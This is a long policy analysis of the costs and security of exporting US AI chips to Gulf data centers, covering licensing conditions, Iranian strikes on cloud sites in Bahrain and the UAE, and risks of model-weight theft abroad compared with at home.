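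Phillips-Robins and colleagues factor in project time, which they estimate at about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 months in the United States. Before accounting for the war, they found that a site in the UAE was worth about 3.5% more than an American one, or roughly $350 million for 100 megawatts. Their listed inputs do not include export licensing or security compliance. A six-month licensing delay would cost about $353 million, enough to cancel the advantage.

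If GovAI is right that costs are about equal, even a small extra security bill would make the UAE slightly more expensive. On the Carnegie figures, the bill would have to reach about $350 million over the life of a 100-megawatt site to cancel the UAE's cost advantage. At a 6% discount rate, and counting the effect on the site's later value, each extra dollar of yearly spending lowers the site's total value by about $12.40 before tax, so the break-even point is about $28 million a year.

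### Guards, audits and separate systems

That sum would pay for 280 more people at $100,000 each. A guard post staffed around the clock needs about five people, so they could cover more than 50 posts.

A more realistic budget is much smaller. The figures below are generous assumptions for a 100-megawatt site, not prices that an operator has reported:

| Measure | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
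| Guards | 60 more guards at $60,000 each | $3.6 million |
| Outside audit to FedRAMP High | A team of specialists for several months | $2 million |
| Staff vetting | 400 checks at $5,000 each | $2 million |
| Separate login, logging and monitoring systems | Software and the staff to run it | $5 million |
| Total | | $12.6 million |

This would reduce the site's value by about $156 million, less than a three-month delay would. The true extra cost could be lower, because any careful operator already pays for guards and monitoring. American cloud companies that sell FedRAMP High services to US agencies can reuse much of their compliance work, whereas G42 would have to do more from scratch.

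Special construction could add a larger one-time cost. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects a capital cost of $37.9 billion for 1,000 megawatts, or about $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts. Computing equipment accounts for 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an AI data center, according to two estimates that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Everything else would cost between $760 million and $1.1 billion per 100 megawatts. If security requirements raised that part by 10%, the operator would pay roughly $76 million to $114 million more. Protection against missiles and drones would be a separate expense.

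Many of these costs barely depend on a site's size. A 10-megawatt data center may need nearly the same audit as a 1-gigawatt campus but has 1% as much computing power to sell, so strict conditions favor large operators.

Negotiating the conditions also takes work. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Talal Al Kaissi, one of G42's main contacts with the Commerce Department, had flown nearly a million miles between Abu Dhabi and Washington to complete the deal. That is roughly 70 round trips.

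BIS's official estimate of the savings from its July 2026 rule covers only the time needed to submit forms, as the law on government paperwork requires. It leaves out security systems, negotiations and lost sales. In the Federal Register, the bureau expected about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would save 25 hours of work and $950, or half an hour and $19 per application. It also expected companies to spend more hours on license exceptions, at an average of 1.5 hours per submission. The paperwork burden could therefore rise overall, even though the rule gives the largest buyers much faster access to chips.

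These buyers now decide how much to spend on security, except where a private contract binds them. Humain still has to meet the unpublished requirements in its license.

### Limits on staff, customers and workloads

Limits on how an operator may use its chips can cost more than guards. A 5% rise in revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, because most costs stay the same. If value falls at the same rate when revenue drops, losing 1% of revenue would reduce the value of a 100-megawatt site by about $170 million, more than the security budget above.

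Customer limits need not cause such a loss. If an Abu Dhabi operator refuses to rent 2,000 chips to a Chinese company and a bank rents them the next day, the operator loses almost nothing. That is the likely result while chips are scarce. But Just Security reported some signs of weakening demand for high-end chips in the region, and a rejected customer is harder to replace in a weak market. The November 2026 limits on large rentals to Chinese-headquartered companies apply to every operator, so they do not particularly disadvantage the Gulf.

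Workload limits could have been more expensive. The 2025 VEU guidelines would have kept the largest training runs out of the Gulf, though BIS never enforced them. Inference keeps chips less busy than training does. If replacing training with inference had reduced average use from 70% to 65%, revenue would have dropped by 7% and the site's value by about 12%, or $1.2 billion. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because operators could have used the idle chips for smaller training runs and fine-tuning.

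Technical protections can also reduce revenue. If encrypting model weights during use slowed a site's chips by 1%, the lost output could cost as much as a three-month delay. An operator choosing between security measures should therefore check their effect on computing speed before considering guards' wages.

The cost of hiring restrictions is harder to estimate. Banning people of certain nationalities or with certain past employers shrinks the pool of recruits and may push up wages, but wages are a small part of the cost of an AI data center. The greater risk is that a repair takes days longer because the site cannot find a qualified engineer.

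### Investment as a price of access

NDTV reported that under the May 2025 agreement, the UAE was to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. The timing of further licenses would depend partly on the UAE's investment plans.

The UAE owns what it buys with its matching investment in the United States, so the investment's cost is the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. At Epoch AI's projected prices, the computing equipment for 35,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. If the matching $3 billion earned one percentage point less in the United States than in the UAE's next-best investment, the cost would be $30 million a year. That is slightly more than the yearly security spending that would cancel the UAE's advantage on the Carnegie figures, and none of it would pay for security.

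The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years but has not broken the sum down by project. Matching a full quota of 500,000 chips every year would take about $430 billion over the decade at the same prices, so most of the pledge must be for other purposes.

BIS cited Emirati investment among its reasons for the July 2026 rule, but it did not require approved companies to invest more in return for their chips. According to Just Security, the administration also obtained no visible new security commitments from the UAE in return for the rule.

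Critics also suspect a private payment. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Emirati money in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company had influenced the rule, and cited a *Politico* report that the administration had overruled warnings from career staff. The letter does not prove that anyone bought the approval. If someone did, the payment, like the official investments, would not be a cost of security.

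### Do conditions speed up approval or drive buyers away?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in November 2025 that the work of meeting American cybersecurity and physical security demands would make it easier for other companies to follow. He also told Semafor that G42's chances of approval would improve as officials learned what it had done. This is plausible, since an official who can see how a company guards its chips has less reason to refuse an export. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have made this a formal exchange by letting companies bypass national limits if they made security commitments.

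The UAE's experience supports this view only in part. Security assurances were vital to the eventual approval, according to The National. But G42 still waited 19 months for its newest chips despite its security contract with Microsoft. It gained license-free access in July 2026, after the UAE had helped the United States in the war with Iran. The rule granting that access calls for G42 to become a US company by April 2027 or reapply, but it does not require better protection for the chips. Good security may sometimes be necessary for approval, but it does not guarantee a quick decision, and political favor can replace it.

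The opposing view is that strict conditions push buyers toward China. Smith himself warned in 2025 that overly restrictive controls could do this, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Biden's policy had "forced these countries into China's arms." Huawei tried to win customers in the UAE. It offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better systems in China, but had made little progress by July 2025, according to NDTV. An Ascend 910B is roughly an eighth as fast as a GB300, so 3,000 of them would have provided about 1% of the computing power that G42's license covered.

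Some Trump officials concluded from the small offer that Huawei could not yet compete. The UAE's behavior suggests the same, since it kept seeking Nvidia's chips throughout the delay. When they arrived, Al Otaiba, its ambassador to Washington, said his country was "not hedging." He had every reason to say so given his position, but in November 2026 Hancock still described the Gulf's commitment to Nvidia as a huge bet.

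Gulf investors have shown an interest in European alternatives to American and Chinese technology. MGX has put more money into a Paris data center anchored by the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. But these investments do not replace hundreds of thousands of chips in Abu Dhabi.

Patel and colleagues expected tight security rules to make the Gulf more reliant on American hardware and software. That is plausible where an operator has built its access controls, monitoring and staff training around American systems, because switching would mean redoing much of that work as well as replacing the chips. A long and unpredictable wait, by contrast, gives the buyer a reason to look for another supplier without tying it any closer to the United States.

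## Do the conditions protect a site in a war?

The public security conditions offer almost no protection against missiles and drones. They deal with intruders, theft and tampering. Even the detailed 2025 VEU guidelines, which BIS never enforced, set no standard for protection against air attack. In 2026 Iranian strikes shut down Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain and caused some customers in Bahrain and the UAE to lose data permanently. The UAE is rethinking the design of its Abu Dhabi campus, but by early December it had not published a new plan.

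### What the strikes did

On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another exploded near one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data center research firm, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are separate enough that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. Iran knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, customers' standard recovery plans failed because they relied on moving work between zones. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app went down during the outage, The Stack reported, though the bank did not name Amazon as the cause.

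Amazon's forecasts became much worse over the next six months. MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on Amazon's machines, kept a dated log of the outage. The table combines MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) with later reports.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Two of three zones impaired; Amazon expects recovery to take at least a day | One zone impaired; same forecast |
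| April | Two zones still impaired | A second zone fails and the whole region goes offline |
| April 30 | Amazon expects recovery to take several months | Same forecast |
| July | No new damage reported | Satellite images show damage to two data centers |
| September 15 | Amazon gives up on data held only in one zone; repairs continue in the other two | Amazon gives up on all data held only in the region |

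Most customers had already moved by September, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Only customers with no copy elsewhere lost data permanently. Amazon waived all March charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and had still not resumed billing at the end of April, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*.

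The July strikes came after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had used cruise missiles against Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Satellite images support the claim that missiles hit the sites but do not prove that Iran destroyed them. Amazon's cloud region there had been offline since April, so the attack interrupted little service. It may have ended hopes of repair, although Amazon has not said how much of the final loss dates from July.

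Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map purportedly showing the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the location is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). No public report shows a strike on the campus. Secrecy would be a weak defense because Epoch AI can track construction of a site this large by satellite.

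### What the conditions cover

If the 2025 VEU guidelines had been in force at Amazon's sites, most of their requirements would have made no difference in March. Guards cannot stop a drone, and an alarm with a 15-minute response time is useful only against a person. The July 2026 UAE rule does not require approved buyers to provide any physical protection. G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which is a company promise, lists no controls that concern air attack. Humain's license conditions are in force but unpublished. They could cover air attack, though nothing suggests that they do.

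The guidelines' one indirect protection was a requirement that operators meet FedRAMP High, which includes backups and an alternate processing site far enough away to escape the same threats. Strict compliance would have prevented the worst of the Bahrain losses. But an auditor thinking of fires and floods might have accepted a second building elsewhere in Abu Dhabi, which might have been too close, since Iran hit two countries on the same day.

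The AI Diffusion Rule's 7% cap would have limited an American operator's losses in an air strike as well as in a seizure, but BIS never enforced it.

Export conditions reasonably include little about missiles, because only the host state or its allies can run an air defense network. BIS could still require measures that a company does control, such as keeping a tested copy of every important system outside the region or building some distance from military bases, but no published condition does so.

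Some ordinary security measures matter more after a strike. Firefighters, soldiers and repair crews may enter server halls normally open only to vetted staff, and guards may have left. Encrypted drives would protect any model weights in the wreckage. An accurate inventory would help the operator work out which chips burned and which were taken, though after a serious fire it may be impossible to tell.

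### The revised plan for Abu Dhabi

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt project. Four of them said it would now probably be a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus.

Plans for the first phase, Stargate UAE, are the most settled. Two sources said construction would go ahead as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Three sources said designers were already adding air defenses, including drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another said blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling were likely.

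Officials were considering putting some halls underground and placing the most sensitive systems, such as those with military data, inside mountains. Abu Dhabi is mostly flat desert, so the mountain sites would probably be in the northern or eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42 neither confirmed nor ruled out the redesign. It told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under continuous review.

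Later news has not settled the matter. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) still described the changes as under consideration three days after the Reuters report. Telecompaper reported that the first two buildings were finished and that Khazna was mobilizing for the campus's next phase in early December. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna was also due to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman site shows that the company can build in several places, but it may have nothing to do with the redesign.

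The campus has stopped using the name "Stargate" for its first phase, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a Bloomberg report by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad but says it is making good progress in the UAE.

### What dispersal changes

Air defenses will stop most attacks but not all. Soliman (2026) reports in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that by May 6, Iran had launched 5,208 drones in the war, of which 253 got through, and 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 got through. He concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible."

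The same figures can support a gloomier view. About 4.9% of the drones got through. If Iran sent 20 at one data center, and each had that chance independently of the others, the probability that at least one would arrive is:

**1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 63%**

If each of ten ballistic missiles has the average 6.8% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 51%. Defenses built around a single site might do better than average, but a determined attacker could send more weapons.

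Dispersal limits how much capacity one drone can stop, but not how many drones get through. On average, about one of those 20 would arrive whether Iran aimed them all at one campus or divided them among five sites. On a single campus, that drone might hit a substation or cooling plant that serves several gigawatts. If the UAE split 5 gigawatts equally among five independent sites, it could stop no more than 1 gigawatt.

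The sites have to be independent for this to work. Five data centers that draw on the same power plant can all fail together. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that in 2019, drone strikes on two processing facilities disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The paper, published before this year's strikes, also warned about undersea cables. Even an undamaged data center can be of little use to customers abroad if its cables are cut. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

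Underground halls are also only partly protected. Rock protects the chips, but the machines still need electricity from outside and a way to release their heat, and some of the power and cooling equipment has to be at the surface.

Dispersal also makes the other dangers harder to manage. Suppose a single campus needs ten guard posts staffed around the clock and each of five smaller sites needs six. At about five guards per post, the operator would go from about 50 guards to 150. The extra wages are minor for a project of this size, but the operator would also need more technicians with access to the servers, and qualified people are already hard to find in the UAE.

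Serving the same model from five sites would also mean protecting five copies of its weights. The links between sites need protection too. If two sites trained a model together and exchanged full 2-terabyte copies every hour, each would send about 556 megabytes a second. That is more than 4,000 times the rate at which the 2025 VEU guidelines would have required extra protection against theft. An operator could avoid these transfers by keeping each training run at one site, but then a single strike could interrupt the whole run.

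Dispersal also makes air defense harder. Soliman writes that governments can give each cluster its own defenses, rely on the national system that protects cities and bases, or combine the two. Every additional site therefore needs either its own interceptors or a share of the national supply. He still recommends dispersal, along with duplicate power and cooling. That is sound advice for protecting against physical attack, as long as the UAE also pays for the extra guarding.

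### What war adds to the cost

The war has probably removed the UAE's small financial advantage over the United States. According to Just Security, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and added war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Just Security called these assumptions relatively conservative.

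The peacetime figures for a 100-megawatt site give a rough idea of what each assumption contributes:

| Assumption | Loss of value per 100 megawatts |
|---|---|
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| 10% higher non-IT construction costs | $76 million to $114 million |
| Insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year | About $236 million |
| Total | $665 million to $703 million |

The insurance figure of $19 million a year assumes capital spending of $3.8 billion. On the Carnegie Endowment's figures, a UAE site was worth about $350 million more than an American one before the war. The three wartime costs total about twice that, so the estimate does not depend on any one of them being exactly right. They would leave the UAE site worth roughly 3% less than the American one, a gap that a subsidy could close.

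The delay is the largest item and the most doubtful. G42 had planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026, and Khazna has finished the buildings. The war therefore does not appear to have delayed the first stage by six months, although commissioning could still run into 2027. Later stages are more exposed to delay, because builders cannot start on a dispersed site until someone has chosen it.

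Insurance could easily cost more than Just Security assumed. An annual premium of about 0.75% of capital spending would by itself cancel the UAE's prewar advantage.

Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Bloomberg that hardening a data center with features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers could add 5% to 7% to its cost. That would not cover missile interceptors. Per 100 megawatts, the added cost would be $190 million to $266 million if the percentage applies to the whole data center, including computing equipment, or less than $80 million if it applies only to the building and its supporting systems.

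The American companies may not bear these costs. Soliman writes that Gulf states often supply the capital for such projects, which greatly reduces the risk to their foreign partners. A government that wants an AI industry for strategic reasons may accept a lower return than a private investor would.

### Is the Gulf fit for critical computing?

Just Security objects that the July rule encourages companies to build critical digital infrastructure within easy range of drones and missiles. The danger will probably outlast this war. Sam Winter-Levy, a co-author of the Carnegie estimates, expects attacks on data centers in the Middle East and elsewhere to become more common as AI becomes more important (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*).

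For now, it is reasonable to argue that the Gulf has too little of the world's AI computing power for its loss to matter much elsewhere. The chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 and Humain in 2025 would fill only about 100 megawatts each in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But those two countries and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts, and the loss would matter more as they complete it.

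The other reply is that computing work can move. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that most of Amazon's customers in the UAE re-established their operations in other regions. An AI company could move faster in one respect, because it would normally have copies of its weights elsewhere and could send users' prompts to another site, but it would still need chips there to answer them. A company might find spare capacity to replace 50 megawatts, but few could replace a full gigawatt at short notice while chips are scarce.

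Work for users in the UAE is the hardest to move elsewhere. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished first phase could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. If Emirati rules required some of their data to stay in the country, these users could not simply switch to a data center in Europe. The UAE therefore has more to lose from a long outage than OpenAI does.

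Soliman argues that the Gulf still has its main attractions of money, energy and location despite the war. He puts the round trip for data between the Gulf and South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. He accepts that strikes on power plants would be a much greater risk. He wrote in May, before the July attacks and before Amazon gave up on the data in Bahrain.

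Companies have so far become more cautious but have not left. An adviser to data center operators in the region told Bloomberg that some international investors were going ahead almost as before while others waited. Around the start of September, Amazon announced up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. That is a quarter of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage, and small enough that Amazon could probably move the work elsewhere if it lost the site.

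## Is a foreign site under these conditions as secure as a domestic one?

A foreign site is probably less secure than a domestic one against its host government and any spies it helps. It can still be better protected than an ordinary American site against dishonest technicians and customers who hide their identities, because US law requires very little of domestic private AI data centers. That advantage depends on the conditions being binding, and among the large Gulf projects, only Humain's in Saudi Arabia clearly still has license conditions in force.

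### What US law requires at home

No federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with access to AI data centers, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. Federal agencies' AI systems in commercial clouds must meet FedRAMP, the program whose highest baseline BIS used for its 2025 VEU guidelines. A company that trains its own model in Virginia doesn't have to meet FedRAMP unless a contract requires it. State laws and industry rules fill some gaps, but few set physical security standards for data centers.

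The federal government recognizes 16 sectors as critical infrastructure and gives each a lead agency. AI is not one of them, and *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, was still calling for its inclusion in August. The American Security Project writes that, as a result, no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data center. Inclusion alone might not create binding standards, since ARI also wants Congress to give the executive branch power to set security baselines.

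Most AI companies also have no duty to report break-ins. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* gives the example of OpenAI, which did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. Humain's license does include reporting requirements, but BIS has not published them.

President Trump took two steps on AI security in 2026, but neither set standards for private data centers. His executive order of June 2 created a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

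On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls concern what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems. Mascellino does not mention guards, staff vetting or the storage of model weights.

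The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of it as "police yourselves." Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although Microsoft runs AI chips in the UAE and Oracle is due to help operate Stargate UAE. The outside auditors could choose to examine how a company protects its weights, but the accord is mainly about the models themselves.

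### One operator in two countries

A fair comparison changes only the country. Suppose an American company runs 35,000 GB300s in Virginia and another 35,000 in Abu Dhabi, with the same software, guards, hiring rules and customers.

Remote hackers would find the two sites about equally hard to attack, since someone in Shanghai can reach either one over the internet and would meet the same defenses. Being in the US does not keep state hackers out. The American Security Project reports that Chinese hackers kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. One group, Volt Typhoon, spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility.

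Local networks can affect a site's security somewhat. Huawei is Saudi Arabia's main supplier of 5G equipment, according to *Global Compute and National Security*, Janet Egan's 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Encryption would keep a site's data unreadable on a hostile network, but the network's supplier might still see when the site was sending data, or cut the connection.

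Insiders are a somewhat greater danger abroad. Technicians at either site could copy the weights, and industry surveys cited by the American Security Project attribute five times as many breaches to insiders as to outsiders. The company would find it harder to run background checks on a migrant workforce in Abu Dhabi. Most of those workers also need Emirati permission to stay in the country, which gives officials a way to pressure them. There is no public case of officials doing this to data center staff.

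The largest difference is the host state's power to compel companies. The US government can compel them too. In June 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to two models. But a company in Virginia can challenge an order in an independent court, and obeying it would not normally give an American model to a foreign government.

Egan writes that all executive, legislative and judicial authority in the UAE ultimately rests with the hereditary rulers of its seven emirates, and that Saudi Arabia's ruler can change laws within weeks. Even if a company's lawyers found no current law that let officials demand its weights, the company could not rely on that for long. G42, the landlord at Stargate UAE, would also be hard to separate from the state, because its chairman has served as the UAE's national security adviser.

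One proposed remedy is a "digital embassy," in which the host country agrees that another country's law will govern the data in a building. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals of this kind. In May 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* said it was unknown whether US officials had adopted the idea, and no such arrangement for Stargate UAE has become public. A digital embassy would make interference more embarrassing for the host, but the host would still control the site's electricity and the roads to it. No public evidence shows that either Gulf government has tried to take data or weights from an American AI site.

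Spies may also find it easier to work near a site abroad. IAPS explains that attackers can work out secrets such as encryption keys by measuring a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. Attackers usually need equipment close to the machines or their power supply. If a foreign agent rented a warehouse beside the Virginia site, the FBI could investigate, but in Abu Dhabi that would be up to the Emirati security services.

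The size of the planned Abu Dhabi campus would offer some protection against the theft of model weights through emissions. If the 10-square-mile campus were square, a building at the center would be about 2.5 km from the nearest edge. But other tenants and their contractors would work inside the boundary, and the UAE may split the campus into smaller sites. There is no public case of anyone stealing a model's weights this way, so the evidence for the danger is mostly technical reasoning.

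Supply-chain risk depends more on who makes the parts than on where the site is. American companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid cooling parts from Chinese manufacturers, according to the American Security Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that such components could carry Chinese "trojan horses" into sensitive US data centers. The Abu Dhabi site would receive many of the same parts. G42 says it uses only Western hardware, but a server from a Western company can contain a Chinese circuit board.

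A site's builders can also be a threat. The Baker Institute (2025) retells a *Le Monde* report about the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which Chinese firms built. In January 2017, technicians noticed that the servers were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m. Investigators found that the servers were sending large amounts of data to Shanghai every night. An American company that chose its own contractors and equipment could reduce this risk in either country, though it would probably have fewer contractors to choose from in Abu Dhabi.

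The other large difference is how much US agencies can help. FBI agents can get a warrant, seize a server and arrest a suspect in Virginia without asking another government, but in Abu Dhabi they would need Emirati cooperation. Just Security argued in July 2026 that the US government now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf," which may make weights harder to protect. The American Security Project says that no legal framework defines what the US government must do to protect privately owned American AI sites abroad.

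The United States may be at less of a disadvantage abroad in intelligence than in police powers. Its intelligence agencies face fewer legal limits when they monitor foreigners overseas than when they monitor people in the United States, although spying on a partner can strain diplomatic relations. Emirati agencies might also catch a Chinese spy themselves and tell Washington, but the United States could not count on that help if Emirati officials were involved in the theft.

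### How real sites compare

In practice, operators use different controls at different sites, so a foreign site under strict conditions could be better guarded than some American ones. The table compares the main cases in December 2026 with an ordinary private site in the United States.

| Site | Security duties under US rules | Possible advantage over an ordinary US site | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
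| Private AI site in the United States | No federal security standard for the site; FedRAMP applies only to federal systems | Used as the baseline | Used as the baseline |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | License conditions in force but unpublished; remote-access rule in force | Reports to the US government; limits on Chinese customers | Saudi state powers; limited reach of US investigators |
| Stargate UAE | No site-security duty for approved buyers; remote-access rule in force | Limits on Chinese customers; G42's staff rules, if they apply there | Emirati state powers; exposure to air attack |
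| Norwegian operator | None from export licenses; remote-access rule in force | Limits on Chinese customers | US investigators need Norwegian cooperation |

Customer checks are the clearest example of a duty that is stricter abroad, because the November 2026 remote-access rule covers operators in Abu Dhabi but apparently not those in Virginia.

The 2025 VEU guidelines called for staff vetting, constant patrols or alarms, limits on outgoing data and a yearly outside audit, none of which federal law requires of a private American site. A technician would probably have found it harder to steal a drive at a Gulf site that followed them than at a careless site in Virginia. But BIS never enforced the guidelines, and the license conditions on approved buyers' chips in the UAE most likely lapsed in July 2026. In principle, then, a foreign site under such conditions can be better guarded than a domestic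 one, but outsiders can't confirm that any Gulf site is today.

Stricter security also has to reduce risk by more than the foreign location adds. Suppose strict conditions cut the yearly chance of insider theft from 4% to 2%. The foreign site would still be more likely than a domestic one to have its weights stolen if its location added more than about two percentage points of risk from the host government and nearby spies. These percentages are illustrative because nobody has published real estimates for a Gulf site.

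A company can also adopt the same controls in Virginia and get their benefit without the host-state risk. Weak rules at home are therefore a good reason to tighten American standards, but not to move the most sensitive work abroad.

Neither a foreign nor a domestic site offers much assurance against the most capable states. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concluded that the AI data centers companies are building are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that those outside the West will be "especially vulnerable." *America's Superintelligence Project* found that U.S. data centers are vulnerable to Chinese espionage too, according to Perrigo's *Time* article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

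RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built site that strictly separates its systems and uses "data diodes," devices that let information travel in only one direction. A company might need a site like this, but none has publicly shown that it has one in the Gulf or the United States.

No independent break-in test, outside audit or government inspection of a Gulf AI site has been made public. The best outside account comes from Georgia Adamson, then a researcher at CSIS, who told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that she had visited a data center in the UAE and seen controls that were robust "in many ways." A visitor can see guards and locked doors, but not a hidden administrator account or a technician who has taken a bribe. Adamson also said that the Commerce Department needed the capacity to check the controls.

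That capacity is doubtful. BIS laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget, according to the American Security Project. Operators rarely publish detailed security tests of American sites either, so nobody outside government and the companies can compare results from the two countries.

### The dispute over theft abroad

Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer in 2024 that people should expect model weights to be "significantly harder to adequately secure" abroad. Konstantin Pilz, the researcher who warned about weaker American intelligence capabilities overseas, thought China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained there.

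Their argument is strongest on the host's powers and the difficulty of investigating a theft, and weaker on remote hacking, because Chinese hackers have repeatedly broken into networks inside the United States. Neither researcher gave a numerical estimate, and both spoke before BIS wrote its detailed guidelines. They might have proved too pessimistic under strict conditions, but most of those conditions no longer bind approved buyers in the UAE.

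Brookings asks which work and which assets can go to which countries, and on what terms, instead of giving a single verdict on foreign sites. It writes that the risks do not "necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable." This is sensible, since serving an older model to Emirati banks puts much less at stake than training a company's newest one. But Brookings has not yet estimated how likely each danger is. It plans to publish its research through about May 2027, a month after G42's approval is due to expire.

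Egan wants the United States and its closest allies to keep the most advanced training, while partners such as the UAE receive less computing power, with safeguards. She reasons that frontier training can reveal unexpected and dangerous abilities, which trusted governments should be the first to manage. She suggests Australia as a possible location because it is politically stable and far from most physical threats.

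Egan's plan would protect research methods and new discoveries better than it would protect finished models. A company that trains a model in Australia and serves it from Abu Dhabi still puts a full copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi. The plan would protect those weights only if the company also kept its newest models out of the Gulf.

Microsoft, G42 and US officials are more confident. Microsoft says its contract with G42 meets or exceeds US standards, and both governments have praised G42's controls. In its July 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS described approved buyers as "trusted entities" with secure access to American technology. *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (Axios, 2025) quotes a statement promising "robust US security standards" for the Abu Dhabi campus. The United States has no general security standard for private AI sites, so such promises mean little unless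 they specify which standard applies.

Patel and colleagues make a more detailed case that the risks are manageable. American cloud companies already protect weights at home with network defenses, hardware controls, physical inspections and staff screening, and they could use the same protections in the UAE. Patel and colleagues also want the UAE to pay for American-led teams that would try to break in and find flaws before real attackers do. Such tests would provide much of the missing evidence if someone outside the companies could see the results.

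In reply, War on the Rocks warns that compliance that looks strict on paper can fail in practice, for example if an outside contractor brings a restricted supplier's equipment back into a site. The plan also offers little protection against the host government. Patel and colleagues treat Emirati intelligence as a partner in screening staff, which would help against China but not against pressure from the UAE itself.

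### Would refusing chips push the Gulf toward China?

Supporters of the deals also argue that China will sell AI chips to the Gulf if the United States does not. This argument bears on export policy but not on whether a site is secure. If Washington refused to sell and American companies stayed away, nobody could steal American model weights from a data center in Abu Dhabi, but the United States would risk losing influence over the UAE's computing. A government could reasonably accept a less secure site to avoid that loss, but it should count the lower security as a disadvantage.

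The threat of Chinese supply looked weak in 2025. Just Security cited estimates that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would produce about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year and 100,000 of the newer 910C. One GB300 is equivalent to roughly eight 910Bs, so the 300,000 would have equaled about 37,500 GB300s, only slightly more than G42's November 2025 license allowed. China also needed most of those chips at home. These estimates are more than a year old, and Egan expects China to export advanced computing aggressively once it can at scale.

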